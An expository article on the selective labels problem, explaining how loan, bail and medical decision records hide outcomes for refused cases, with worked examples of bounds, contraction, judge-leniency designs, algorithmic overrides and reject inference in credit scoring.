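# What AI systems learn from records of past refusals and objections

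## What a record of past decisions contains and leaves out

A decision record contains what a decision-maker knew about a past case, what they decided and, sometimes, what happened next. Banks keep these records for loan applications, courts for bail hearings, hospitals for diagnostic tests and online platforms for posts that users report. Developers train AI systems on them to predict the outcome of a new case or to decide the case. Developers of software agents and chatbots similarly train systems on logs of the actions an overseer blocked and the requests a model declined.

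Records of past decisions have gaps because a decision can determine whether anyone observes the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

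### The parts of a record

Most work on the subject describes a case with three symbols. The features, x, are the facts on file, such as income or prior convictions. The decision, d, is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The outcome, y, is what happened afterwards. A fourth symbol, r, is 1 if the case entered the log and 0 if it didn't. It is easy to forget because the log has no rows where r is 0.

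Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants. Half have long credit histories; the bank approves all 500, and 450 repay. The other 500 have short histories. A loan officer interviews each of them, writes nothing down and approves 100, of whom 90 repay. The officer refuses the other 400, but 240 of them would have repaid, which a real bank could not know. The true repayment rate among applicants with short histories is therefore 330 in 500, or 66%.

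Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels, which are the answers attached to past cases, as closely as possible. A label may be an outcome (the borrower repaid) or a past decision (the officer refused), and a column headed "good" or "bad" could hold either. Because health researchers have had trouble with problems of this kind, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that dataset builders document who chose the labels and how they produced them.

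The interview in the example is unrecorded information, meaning facts the decision-maker used that are absent from the data. D'Amour (2025), who met the problem while advising a microlending company, calls such facts "intangibles" in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. In medicine, *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives the examples of how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks. Applicants can also act on facts that are not in the data. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, note that a lender sees repayment only if the bank makes an offer and the applicant accepts its terms, and the applicant also has private reasons for that decision.

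### Four kinds of record

Loan and bail records contain outcomes only for people who were granted a loan or released. Somebody trusted these people, so their cases tend to look better than the rest. Rambachan and colleagues, like many in the field, write the observed outcome as the decision multiplied by the true outcome, which gives every refused applicant a zero. Statisticians read that zero as a missing outcome, but a training script treats it as an ordinary value unless the programmer masks it.

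Records of audits, searches and medical tests have a different gap, because they show an outcome only for cases that someone examined. In *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, each traffic-stop entry consists of the driver's and officer's details, whether the officer searched, and the result. The driver either had contraband or didn't before any search, whereas a refused loan has no repayment to discover. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly distinguishes a label that exists for everyone but stays hidden from one that exists only after acceptance. The selection also tends to run the opposite way from lending, because doctors test the patients they worry about, so the cases with results look worse than the rest.

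Facts missing from a record can sometimes be learned later from other information. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, used later cardiac events to check heart-disease models on patients whom doctors had never tested. They trained three models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass, using electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the coronary arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. The researchers then ran them on 65,854 emergency visits that had led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and compared the predictions with major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. Scores below 0.5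 mean that the patients whom the models rated safer tended to have more events.

Unrecorded information explains the reversal. A doctor sends someone with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only when something else is alarming, perhaps the symptoms or a blood test. Normal tracings therefore accompany disease unusually often among tested patients, and a model trained on those patients learns to treat a normal tracing as a warning. Schubert and colleagues varied the disease and found the pattern they expected. A model trained to detect blocked arteries, which usually show on an ECG, scored 0.709 among untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the tracing normal, scored 0.310. A cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough sign of missed disease, and it is not the outcome the models learned to predict. However, the three original models also ranked patients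 in the wrong order when the outcome was death alone, so the choice of outcome is unlikely to explain the reversal.

Some datasets contain guesses in place of missing results. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical datasets that label every untested patient as healthy. If doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, a model trained on such data can learn that women need the test less.

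Logs that hold only objections, such as user reports or complaints, contain even less information. An unreported case may be acceptable, or it may be bad and nobody complained. Fifty reports could mean fifty bad posts, all reported, or five thousand with one in a hundred reported. Positive-unlabelled learning methods handle such data. They work from confirmed examples of one class and a mixed pool of unchecked cases. The key quantity is the chance that a true case gets labelled, and *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for when that chance varies from case to case. In its example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the person's money and how severe the symptoms are.

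In the last kind of record, the decision serves as the label. A developer can turn any file that contains decisions into such a record by training on the decision, d, and ignoring the outcome, y. Part of the appeal is that every case has a label, but the model learns to predict what the decision-maker would do. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained one algorithm on defendants' behaviour and another on judges' decisions, and used the second to study the judges' mistakes.

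### What each method learns about short credit histories

The invented bank's file can serve as an example of all of these. The table shows what a developer would conclude about applicants with short histories under each treatment of the same 500 people.

| Treatment of the record | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on approved loans only | 90 of 100 | 90% repay |
| Copy the officer's decisions | 100 of 500 | 20% approved |
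| Use the refusal log alone | 400 of an unknown total | no rate |
| Enter refused applicants as not repaying | 90 of 500 | 18% repay |
| Enter refused applicants as not defaulting | 490 of 500 | 98% repay |
| Truth | 330 of 500 | 66% repay |

The 90% repayment rate is correct for the applicants with short histories whom the officer approved, but not for all applicants with short histories. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses this difference in symbols. The developer wants P(y | x), the chance of an outcome given the features, but gets P(y | x, d = 1), the chance given the features and a human approval. The two differ here because the officer used the interviews to pick applicants who were more likely to repay. If the interviews had been worthless, the 100 approved applicants would have repaid at about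 66%, like everyone else with a short history, and the record would have been a fair sample. The approved loans are therefore more misleading when the officer applies more skill that the record leaves out.

A system that copies the decisions would approve 20% of a group in which 66% would repay. That might be right for a very cautious lender, but the 20% figure doesn't estimate how many would repay. The refusal log doesn't even show the approval rate, since 400 refusals could come from 401 applicants or from 400,000.

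Splitting the true rate into its parts shows where the ignorance lies:

P(repay) = P(repay | approved) × P(approved) + P(repay | refused) × P(refused)

For short histories this is 0.90 × 0.20 plus an unknown number × 0.80. The total is 18% if none of the refused applicants would have repaid and 98% if all of them would have. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls these limits the worst-case bounds, and they require no assumption about how the officer chose. The gap between them, 80 percentage points, equals the share of applicants whom the officer refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, without restrictions on how the selection worked, every possible repayment rate among the refused fits the observed data equally well, so the record gives no reason to prefer one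 total in the range over another.

To get from the range to a single figure, a developer needs assumptions, usually missing at random and overlap. Outcomes are missing at random when, among people with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. For the bank, this would mean that 90% of the refused applicants, or 360 people, would also have repaid. The actual number is 240. The bank can't discover the error, because the only evidence against the assumption is how people who never got a loan would have repaid. Molinari therefore calls the assumption non-refutable. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, regards it as rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation, but highly credible in an ideal randomised experiment. If the officer had picked the 100 names at random,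 about 66 of those people would have repaid.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of case had some chance of each decision. For predicting repayment, the chance of approval is what matters, because lenders can observe repayment only on loans they approve. Bail law can prevent overlap. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that New Hampshire may deny release to anyone arrested for murder, so a model has few or no released murder defendants to learn from and has to extrapolate from other people. Fixed thresholds have a similar effect. If doctors test only patients with a certain symptom, the training data have what Chang and Wiens call "holes".

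Judged on recorded features alone, the bank passes this test, because one in five applicants with a short history got a loan. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) applies the condition to recorded and unrecorded features together, and the bank may well fail that version. If the officer turned down everyone who interviewed badly, those applicants had no chance of a loan, and the file does not show who they were.

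A common repair is to reweight the data, counting each approved applicant several times to stand in for similar people who were refused. With one approval in five, each of the 100 approved applicants counts five times, and the result is 450 in 500, still 90%. Schubert and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulation, where weights built from the model's own inputs did not stop the ranking from reversing. Weights built from each case's true chance of being tested restored a useful ranking, but they used information hidden from the model.

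Statisticians disagree about whether a range as wide as 18% to 98% is worth reporting. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. Manski himself thinks a wide range is an honest account of what the data support, and that stronger assumptions give a narrower range but make it less credible. Cochran has a point about the bank's lending policy, since almost any break-even repayment rate falls inside the range. But D'Amour observes that a model stricter than the loan officers is easy to check, because every applicant it would approve already has a repayment record. The uncertainty grows with the share of applicants whom the officers refused but the model would accept, and a lender hoping to widen access to credit most wants to know about those applicants.

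### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose the bank waits until it has 100,000 applications in the same proportions, with officers who choose in the same way. It now has 10,000 approved loans to people with short histories, 9,000 of them repaid, and 40,000 refusals. The approved loans still give an estimate of 90%, and the bounds are still 18% and 98%. Only the sampling error around that wrong estimate has shrunk, from about six percentage points either way to about 0.6, so the estimate appears ten times as precise.

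Econometricians have distinguished statistical imprecision from identification problems since Tjalling Koopmans did so in 1949. Imprecision shrinks as a sample grows, but an identification problem would remain even in an infinite sample because, as Manski explains, each new batch of cases has its own missing outcomes. Missing outcomes also affect tests of a finished model. Chen and colleagues show that as labelled cases accumulate, the error rate on them converges to the rate among approved people, which generally differs from the rate in the whole population. For example, a model that predicts repayment for every applicant to the invented bank is wrong on 10% of approved loans but would be wrong on 22% of all 1,000 applicants.

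Outside data on the whole group can narrow the range. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The rate for the whole group is 2% according to published incidence statistics, which leaves roughly 1% for the women without a mammogram. A similar figure would answer the bank's question. If 66% of all applicants with short histories would repay, then 60% of the refused would. Such a figure is much harder to get in lending. Cancer is usually found eventually, with or without a mammogram, but a lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, and figures from other lenders cover only the people those lenders approved.

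## Outcomes hidden by refusal in bail decisions

Bail records have the same gap as loan records, but researchers can narrow it in a way that bank records often don't allow. In New York City, cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so several judges see much the same mix of defendants. Some release far more people than others, so their cases include outcomes for defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. Much of the research comparing judges with algorithms relies on this difference.

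In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge may release the defendant outright, set money bail or order detention, though researchers often reduce these choices to release or not. By law, judges must predict what the defendant would do if released. In most places they consider the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, but when Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York, judges there were supposed to consider only missed court dates. The researchers chose bail because its purpose is so narrow. A sentencing judge also has to weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending well would not necessarily sentence well.

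### Why released defendants are not a fair test

Let z stand for what the judge sees but nobody records, such as the defendant's demeanour, and keep x for the facts on file. The outcome, y, is 1 if the defendant would fail to appear in court after release and 0 if they would appear. The judge's decision, d, depends on both x and z, while an algorithm's predicted risk, m(x), depends on x alone. Selective labels arise because the record contains x and d for every defendant but y only where d = 1, meaning release. The algorithm's average error over all defendants is

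error = error among released × P(released) + error among detained × P(detained)

and nobody can calculate the error among the detained. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, a paper of 2021, therefore treats average error as unknowable from such data without further assumptions. The same goes for any gap between groups that depends on the true outcome.

Developers commonly test a model only on the cases that have outcomes. The New York algorithm scored 0.707 among released defendants on the ranking scale used for the heart-disease models, where 0.5 is chance. This score cannot show whether the algorithm would improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges rank defendants by risk. In a court that releases half of its defendants, even an algorithm with a very high score would add nothing if the judges ranked people perfectly and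 detained the riskier half, while a weak algorithm would help if they decided by coin toss.

Comparing an algorithm with the judge on the released sample is also unfair to the judge. The judge released everyone in it, so it contains all of the judge's mistaken releases and none of the correct detentions. An algorithm that flags a few of these people will catch some failures that the judge missed.

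The problem also arises in medicine, sometimes with higher stakes. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, and those decisions can depend on the same prognosis that a model is meant to provide. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues that testing a model on observed outcomes is not enough in this setting, and that the assumptions needed to infer the missing outcomes are hard to justify.

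### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed contraction, a method for comparing a model with judges without guessing what detained defendants would have done. The outcomes of defendants released by a lenient judge are all on record, so an analyst can hypothetically detain more of them and count the failures among those still released.

Suppose the most lenient judge in a city hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, 90 of whom fail to appear. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800 defendants, 70 of whom fail to appear. An analyst can use these records to estimate how a model would do at the stricter judge's release rate.

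1. Start with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants.
2. Work out how many more people to detain. An 80% release rate means 200 detentions per 1,000 cases. The lenient judge has made 100 of them, which leaves 100.
3. Rank the 900 by the model's predicted risk and detain the top 100 on paper. Suppose that 40 of these had failed to appear.
4. Subtract those 40 from the original 90. That leaves 50 failures among the 800 people still released.

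The model's choices leave 50 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 70, or 5% against 7% of all defendants heard. Some of the drop from 90 would happen under any rule, since people in jail cannot choose to miss court. If the analyst had picked the extra 100 defendants to jail at random, they would have included about 10 failures and left 80, which is more than under either the stricter judge or the model.

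Contraction works only if cases reach judges more or less at random. Otherwise the lenient judge may have had lower-risk defendants, and the 50 failures would reflect the caseload. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within those groups, they found no systematic relation between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics. Economists call this approach an examiner or judge design and use it for many other questions. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) demonstrates it using the effects of pretrial detention.

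The method also requires a lenient enough judge. The example can't show how the model would perform at a 95% release rate, because no judge released that many people. If the most lenient judge heard few cases, the estimate will be imprecise.

Finally, the method assumes that judges choose whom to detain in much the same way. The lenient judge chose the first 100 people to detain and the model chose the others, which left 800 people released. If that judge is unusually good at recognizing risky defendants in the courtroom, the method attributes that skill to the model. A model working alone might also release some of the 100 people the judge detained, and their outcomes are unknown.

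### How New York judges chose whom to detain

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The researchers set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check and trained their algorithm on released defendants in 80% of the rest. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. The algorithm used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. In their New York results, "crime" means failure to appear.

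The algorithm predicted an average risk of 62.6% for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of this group. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, 62.7% were rearrested before their cases ended, and 4.8% were rearrested for murder, rape or robbery. So the judges had not released only the safe defendants in this group.

These figures do not yet prove a mistake, because a judge might know that a defendant is likely to miss court and still think jail is too harsh. Judges record their decisions but not their predictions, so one judge's cases are not enough to tell whether that judge predicts poorly or sets a high bar for detention. Comparing judges can distinguish the two. If judges rank defendants by risk in the same way and differ only in where they set the bar, the additional people a stricter judge detains should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

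The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second group's additional detentions could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The rest were spread over people with lower predicted risk. The stricter groups showed the same pattern.

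Contraction measures the resulting loss. The second group detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. Detaining the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. The algorithm could also have matched the 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 points more. On average across the four stricter groups, the algorithm would have achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in failures with the same number of extra detentions, or the same reduction with 48.2% as many.

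### Results that depend on imputed outcomes

The study's best-known results come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks every defendant and decides all the releases, including those of some people whom judges had detained. The researchers imputed outcomes for these people from the failure rate of released defendants with similar files, much as lenders do for rejected borrowers. Failures to appear fell by 24.7% at the judges' release rate, and detention fell by 42% when failures were held constant.

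The table separates the estimates that need such guesses from those that do not.

| Simulation or comparison | Imputed outcomes? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants in the riskiest 1% | No | 56.3% failed to appear |
| Stricter judges' extra detentions, chosen by predicted risk | No | Reduction in failures 75.8% larger |
| Detaining everyone above a high risk threshold | No | 11.8% fewer failures, 2.9 points more detention |
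| Ranking all defendants, same release rate | Yes | 24.7% fewer failures |
| Ranking all defendants, same failure rate | Yes | 42% fewer people detained |
| National data, same release rate | Yes | 18.8% fewer failures or new arrests |
| National data, same rate of failures or arrests | Yes | 24.5% fewer people detained |

The national figures, which cover 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, show that the New York pattern also holds elsewhere. They are weaker evidence because the dataset does not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction and had to rely on imputation for any policy that released more people.

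The 24.7% figure rests mostly on recorded outcomes rather than imputed ones. With the release rate fixed, each change jails one person whom a judge released and releases one whom a judge detained. Only the second person's outcome has to be imputed, since the first person's is on record. Kleinberg and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found that most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released. The 42% figure depends more on imputation because it requires releasing many more people than it sends to jail.

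### What judges see that the file lacks

What judges notice in court, like what the loan officer learns in interviews, can make released defendants a poor guide to detained ones. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with gang tattoos. Suppose that 100 young defendants have identical files, but 20 have a tattoo that judges recognise as a warning. The judges release the other 80, of whom 8 fail to appear. Imputation assigns the tattooed defendants the same 10% rate and predicts 2 failures among them. If their true rate is 80%, 16 would fail to appear if released.

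The researchers tested whether the most lenient judges had such a skill. They trained a model only on people whom those judges had released, then applied it to people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been detaining risky defendants based on what they saw in court, the model would have underestimated the failure rate among people released by the stricter judges. Its predictions were close to the actual rates. When a judge released more people than usual, the released defendants also behaved no better than their files predicted. A model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the files also outperformed the judges, which suggests that much of what they noticed in the courtroom misled them.

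However, all of these checks use released defendants, so they cannot detect a warning sign that leads every judge to refuse release. If no judge ever releases a tattooed defendant, the defendants released by lenient and strict judges will look equally safe, and the model will appear well calibrated throughout. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions to help fill this gap where the experts are consistent. This helps if the experts agree because of what they know, but it builds their error into the model if they share a prejudice.

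A safer response is to calculate a worst case. At each level of predicted risk, Kleinberg and colleagues used the imputed rate only for the share of defendants whom the most lenient group of judges released, and assumed that everyone else would fail to appear. Ranking all defendants still kept 58.3% of the original reduction in failures, which fell from 24.7% to about 14%, and 44.2% of the original reduction in detention, which fell from 42% to about 19%. These lower figures still rely on the judges' caseloads being comparable, but the tattoo problem doesn't undermine them, because they already assume that everyone beyond the lenient judges' release rate would fail to appear.

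Most analysts would find that assumption too pessimistic. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy provide bounds for intermediate cases, in which the analyst limits how much detained people can differ from released people with the same file. Suppose judges release half of a group and 10% of the released half fail to appear. If the detained half would have failed to appear at one to three times that rate, the rate for the whole group lies between 10% and 20%. Nobody can confirm the factor of three from the record, so a careful analyst would report how the range changes as the factor grows.

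Comparing several judges' records can narrow the range without any assumption about the judges' skill. In the contraction example, the stricter judge had 70 failures and 200 detentions, so between 70 and 270 of those 1,000 defendants would fail to appear if everyone went free. The lenient judge's figures give a range of 90 to 190. If cases reach the two judges at random, their caseloads are comparable, so the true number must lie in both ranges, which here means between 90 and 190. Repeating the calculation for each kind of defendant helps when one judge is lenient with the young and another with the old.

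Ashesh Rambachan uses bounds of this kind to test whether judges make prediction mistakes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 older defendants with clean records, and 5 of them fail to appear. At most 10 of the 100 would then fail if all were released. A strict judge releases 60 of a similar 100 and 3 fail, so at most 7 of the 40 detained, or 17.5%, would have failed. The strict judge also releases some young defendants with long histories of missing court, and 40% of them fail to appear. If a judge predicted risk accurately and detained everyone above a fixed level, the average risk would be below that level among those released and above it among those detained. The strict judge could not have done this, whatever they noticed in the courtroom, because the young defendants they released failed more often than the older defendants they detained would have.

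The test assumes that the judge holds both groups to the same level of risk. A judge who thinks jail does more harm to the young could fail it without mispredicting anything. The same objection applies to Kleinberg and colleagues, who tried to meet it by checking other outcomes that judges might care about. Ranking defendants by risk of missing court also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, at the same release rate. The study had no data on jobs or family circumstances, so it could not check whether judges were releasing people who had more to lose from jail.

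### Racial disparity

A gap in release rates alone cannot establish discrimination. If judges release 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants, the gap may reflect a difference in risk between the groups. Researchers cannot check this directly because they don't know what jailed defendants would have done if released. Studies that use differences between judges can address this problem in two ways.

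The first concerns defendants on the margin of release. In the contraction example, the lenient judge released 100 more people than the stricter judge and had 20 more failures. If the lenient judge would also release everyone whom the stricter judge releases, 20% of those 100 additional people failed to appear. An analyst can calculate this rate separately by race. If marginal white defendants failed at 25% and marginal Black defendants at 15%, judges would be releasing white defendants at a level of risk for which they detained Black ones. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* develops an estimator along these lines, based on an outcome test associated with the economist Gary Becker. The test requires information only about people on the margin, so it avoids the common criticism that judge designs describe no one else.

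The second way compares white and Black defendants who would behave identically if released, whether or not they are near the margin. It requires an estimate of how many people in each group would fail to appear if judges released everyone. Researchers estimate this from the trend across judges. Failures rose from 70 to 90 as releases rose from 800 to 900, so a straight line gives 110 failures at 1,000. The lenient judge therefore released 810 of the 890 people who would appear, or 91%, and 90 of the 110 who would not, or 82%. An analyst can calculate both percentages separately for each race, then compare release rates for defendants who would behave the same way.

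The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the trend continues in a straight line. The last 100 defendants, whom even the lenient judge detained, may be much riskier than the trend implies, and the bounds are consistent with any total up to 190. The estimate is more reliable the closer the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone.

The same method can detect discrimination by algorithms. An algorithm that never sees race can still recommend release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would behave the same way, if the facts on file differ systematically between them. In New York City bail data, correcting for these differences removed the disparity and made the predictions more accurate, because the correction accounted for the missing outcomes.

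Kleinberg and colleagues instead examined the racial makeup of the defendants who were jailed. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the defendants detained under the judges and 90.1% under the algorithm. When the researchers stopped the algorithm from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it still reduced failures by almost as much. This is encouraging, but a jail with the same racial mix as before can still hold Black defendants who are safer than the white defendants sent home.

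Prejudice among judges can also lead a model to treat a group more favourably than the judges did. Suppose judges release a Black defendant only when something in the courtroom is unusually reassuring. The Black defendants in the training data will then be safer than their files suggest, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of other Black defendants with similar files.

### What happens when judges can override an algorithm

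The simulations assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but in practice they often don't. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, and the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The actual increase was four points, from 63% to 67%.

Overrides might be useful, since a judge may know something that the algorithm does not. But they are hard to evaluate, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, no one sees how that person would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed judge-based methods for this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) and applied them to bail. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the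 judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. On this evidence, a court would lose more by letting every judge override the algorithm than by banning overrides, though a ban would lose whatever that 10% contribute.

Recommendations can also change decisions for reasons other than the information they convey. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains for a general audience that judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright attributes the change to reduced liability, since a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant goes on to do something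 terrible.

This complicates an argument that Kleinberg and colleagues drew from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. The experimenters gave bail guidelines based on statistical predictions to a randomly chosen half of sixteen judges, and those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that judges already pursuing their own aims well would have ignored the guidelines, so the change suggests that these judges had been making mistakes. Given Albright's result, a judge may instead have predicted the risk correctly all along and followed the guideline because it offered protection.

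### Methods that assume less

A randomized trial can answer some of these questions without a theory of how judges choose. Ben-Michael and colleagues set out such a method in 2025, and D'Amour explains it for practitioners. A court randomly selects the cases in which the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation, and the judge makes the final decision in every case. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the recommendation and 1,000 with it. Without it, they release 800 people, of whom 70 fail to appear and 730 appear. With it, they release 850, of whom 75 fail to appear and 775 appear.

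The number of people detained needlessly is unknown in both groups. But because the groups were formed at random, they should contain about the same number of people, N, who would appear if released. The judges working alone needlessly detained N − 730 people, and the judges with the recommendation needlessly detained N − 775. The difference is 45, whatever N is. In this example, the recommendation led to 5 more failures and 45 fewer needless detentions, and a court can decide how to weigh these outcomes.

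Unlike contraction, this comparison does not require a very lenient judge or judges who select defendants in similar ways. It does require random assignment of the recommendations, or an observational study that the analyst can adjust to resemble a trial. It also assumes that a defendant's behaviour depends on the decision and not on how the judge reached it, and that one defendant's release does not affect another's behaviour.

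An algorithm acting alone is harder to evaluate, because it would release some people whom the judges in both groups detained. The trial therefore gives only bounds, but they can be tighter than those from contraction. Suppose the algorithm would release 850 people in each group of 1,000. Among those 850, the judges working alone released 710 who appeared and 30 who did not. The judges with the recommendation released 705 who appeared and 45 who did not.

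The first group shows that the algorithm would have between 30 and 140 failures, and the second that it would have between 45 and 145. Both ranges must hold, so the number is between 45 and 140. Contraction would use only the more lenient group and give a range of 45 to 145. The improvement is small with these numbers, but it has no downside. D'Amour notes that no method can do better without further assumptions about the judges.

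Liu and colleagues drop random assignment as well. They study the frontier between fairness and accuracy, comparing algorithms on three numbers: error in one group, error in another, and the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. This matters legally in the United States, where an employer's selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

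Missing outcomes make the positions of both the algorithm and its rivals uncertain. Liu and colleagues therefore check every possible set of hidden outcomes, each time using the same set for the algorithm and its rivals. Some algorithms are not on the frontier under any set. Suppose that in each racial group, judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants with no criminal record, and 855 of the 900 appear. Even if all 100 detained defendants would have failed to appear, an algorithm that detains everyone with no record is wrong about at least 855 of every 1,000. Releasing them all would reduce its errors in both groups, and would not change the gap in release rates if they make up the same share of each group.

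When the data rule an algorithm out in this way, Liu and colleagues can construct a single replacement that reduces errors in both groups without worsening fairness, whatever the hidden outcomes are. A court could adopt it without knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. The result applies when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar decision rates are across groups. This fairness measure helps because decision rates do not depend on the missing outcomes.

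For other measures, Liu and colleagues again assume overlap and outcomes missing at random, which lets them estimate the frontier itself instead of a range of possible frontiers. But the outcomes are not missing at random if judges act on tattoos that the file doesn't mention.

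## Inferring what rejected loan applicants would have done

Bail researchers can compare judges who apply different standards to similar defendants, but many lenders apply only one standard. They use a scorecard, a formula that turns an application into a number, and refuse everyone below a cut-off. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) explains two errors that a lender risks when it builds its next scorecard from approved loans. The formula may give the wrong weight to some facts, and the cut-off may be wrong because past borrowers default less often than applicants in general would. The risk grows with the share of people the lender refuses. *Reject inference in application scorecards* (Nguyen, 2016) describes a French consumer-finance bank that had repayment histories for only 56,016 of 198,587 applications from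 new customers.

Lenders responded with reject inference: they assigned estimated outcomes to refused applicants and then trained their models on all applicants. The crudest version counts every refusal as a default, which produced the 18% estimate for the invented bank. Other methods are less drastic, but each relies on an assumption about the outcomes missing from the record.

### Reweighting and extrapolation

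To reweight a loan file, the analyst trains a model to predict approval and sorts all applicants into bands by score. If a band contains A approved and R rejected applicants, the analyst gives each approved applicant a weight of (A + R)/A.

The method assumes that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved ones in their band, which is why it left the invented bank's estimate at 90%. Reweighting also becomes unstable when a lender approves very few applicants of one type. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank that had accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One borrower had a weight of 307, and the weighted data held about as much information as 342 equally weighted cases.

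In extrapolation, analysts fit a model to approved loans, use it to predict whether refused applicants would have defaulted, and train a second model on both groups. Some analysts label every refused applicant above a certain predicted risk as a defaulter. Others use fuzzy augmentation, which enters each refused applicant twice, once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, and weights the two entries by their predicted probabilities.

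This method assumes that an applicant's file relates to repayment in the same way for refused applicants as for approved ones. The first model was already right if that is true, and the second model repeats its mistakes if it isn't. Crook and Banasik add that the second model's standard errors will be too small, because the calculation treats guessed outcomes as observed ones.

Such a model predicts what rejected applicants would have done, but its predictions can be mistaken for evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used an existing scorecard to score rejected applicants and found none in the low-risk category. This shows only that the scores match the earlier underwriters' decisions, because nobody had seen a rejected business repay or default. The study nevertheless concluded that the rejections reflected genuine risk and that the scorecard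 could be extended to new applicants with little credit history.

### Score bands and credit-bureau data

Parcelling lets the analyst assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved borrowers with similar predicted risk. The analyst sorts all applicants into bands by predicted risk and multiplies the default rate among approved borrowers in each band by a chosen factor. The analyst then randomly labels the refused applicants in each band as good or bad, using the adjusted rate as the proportion of bad labels.

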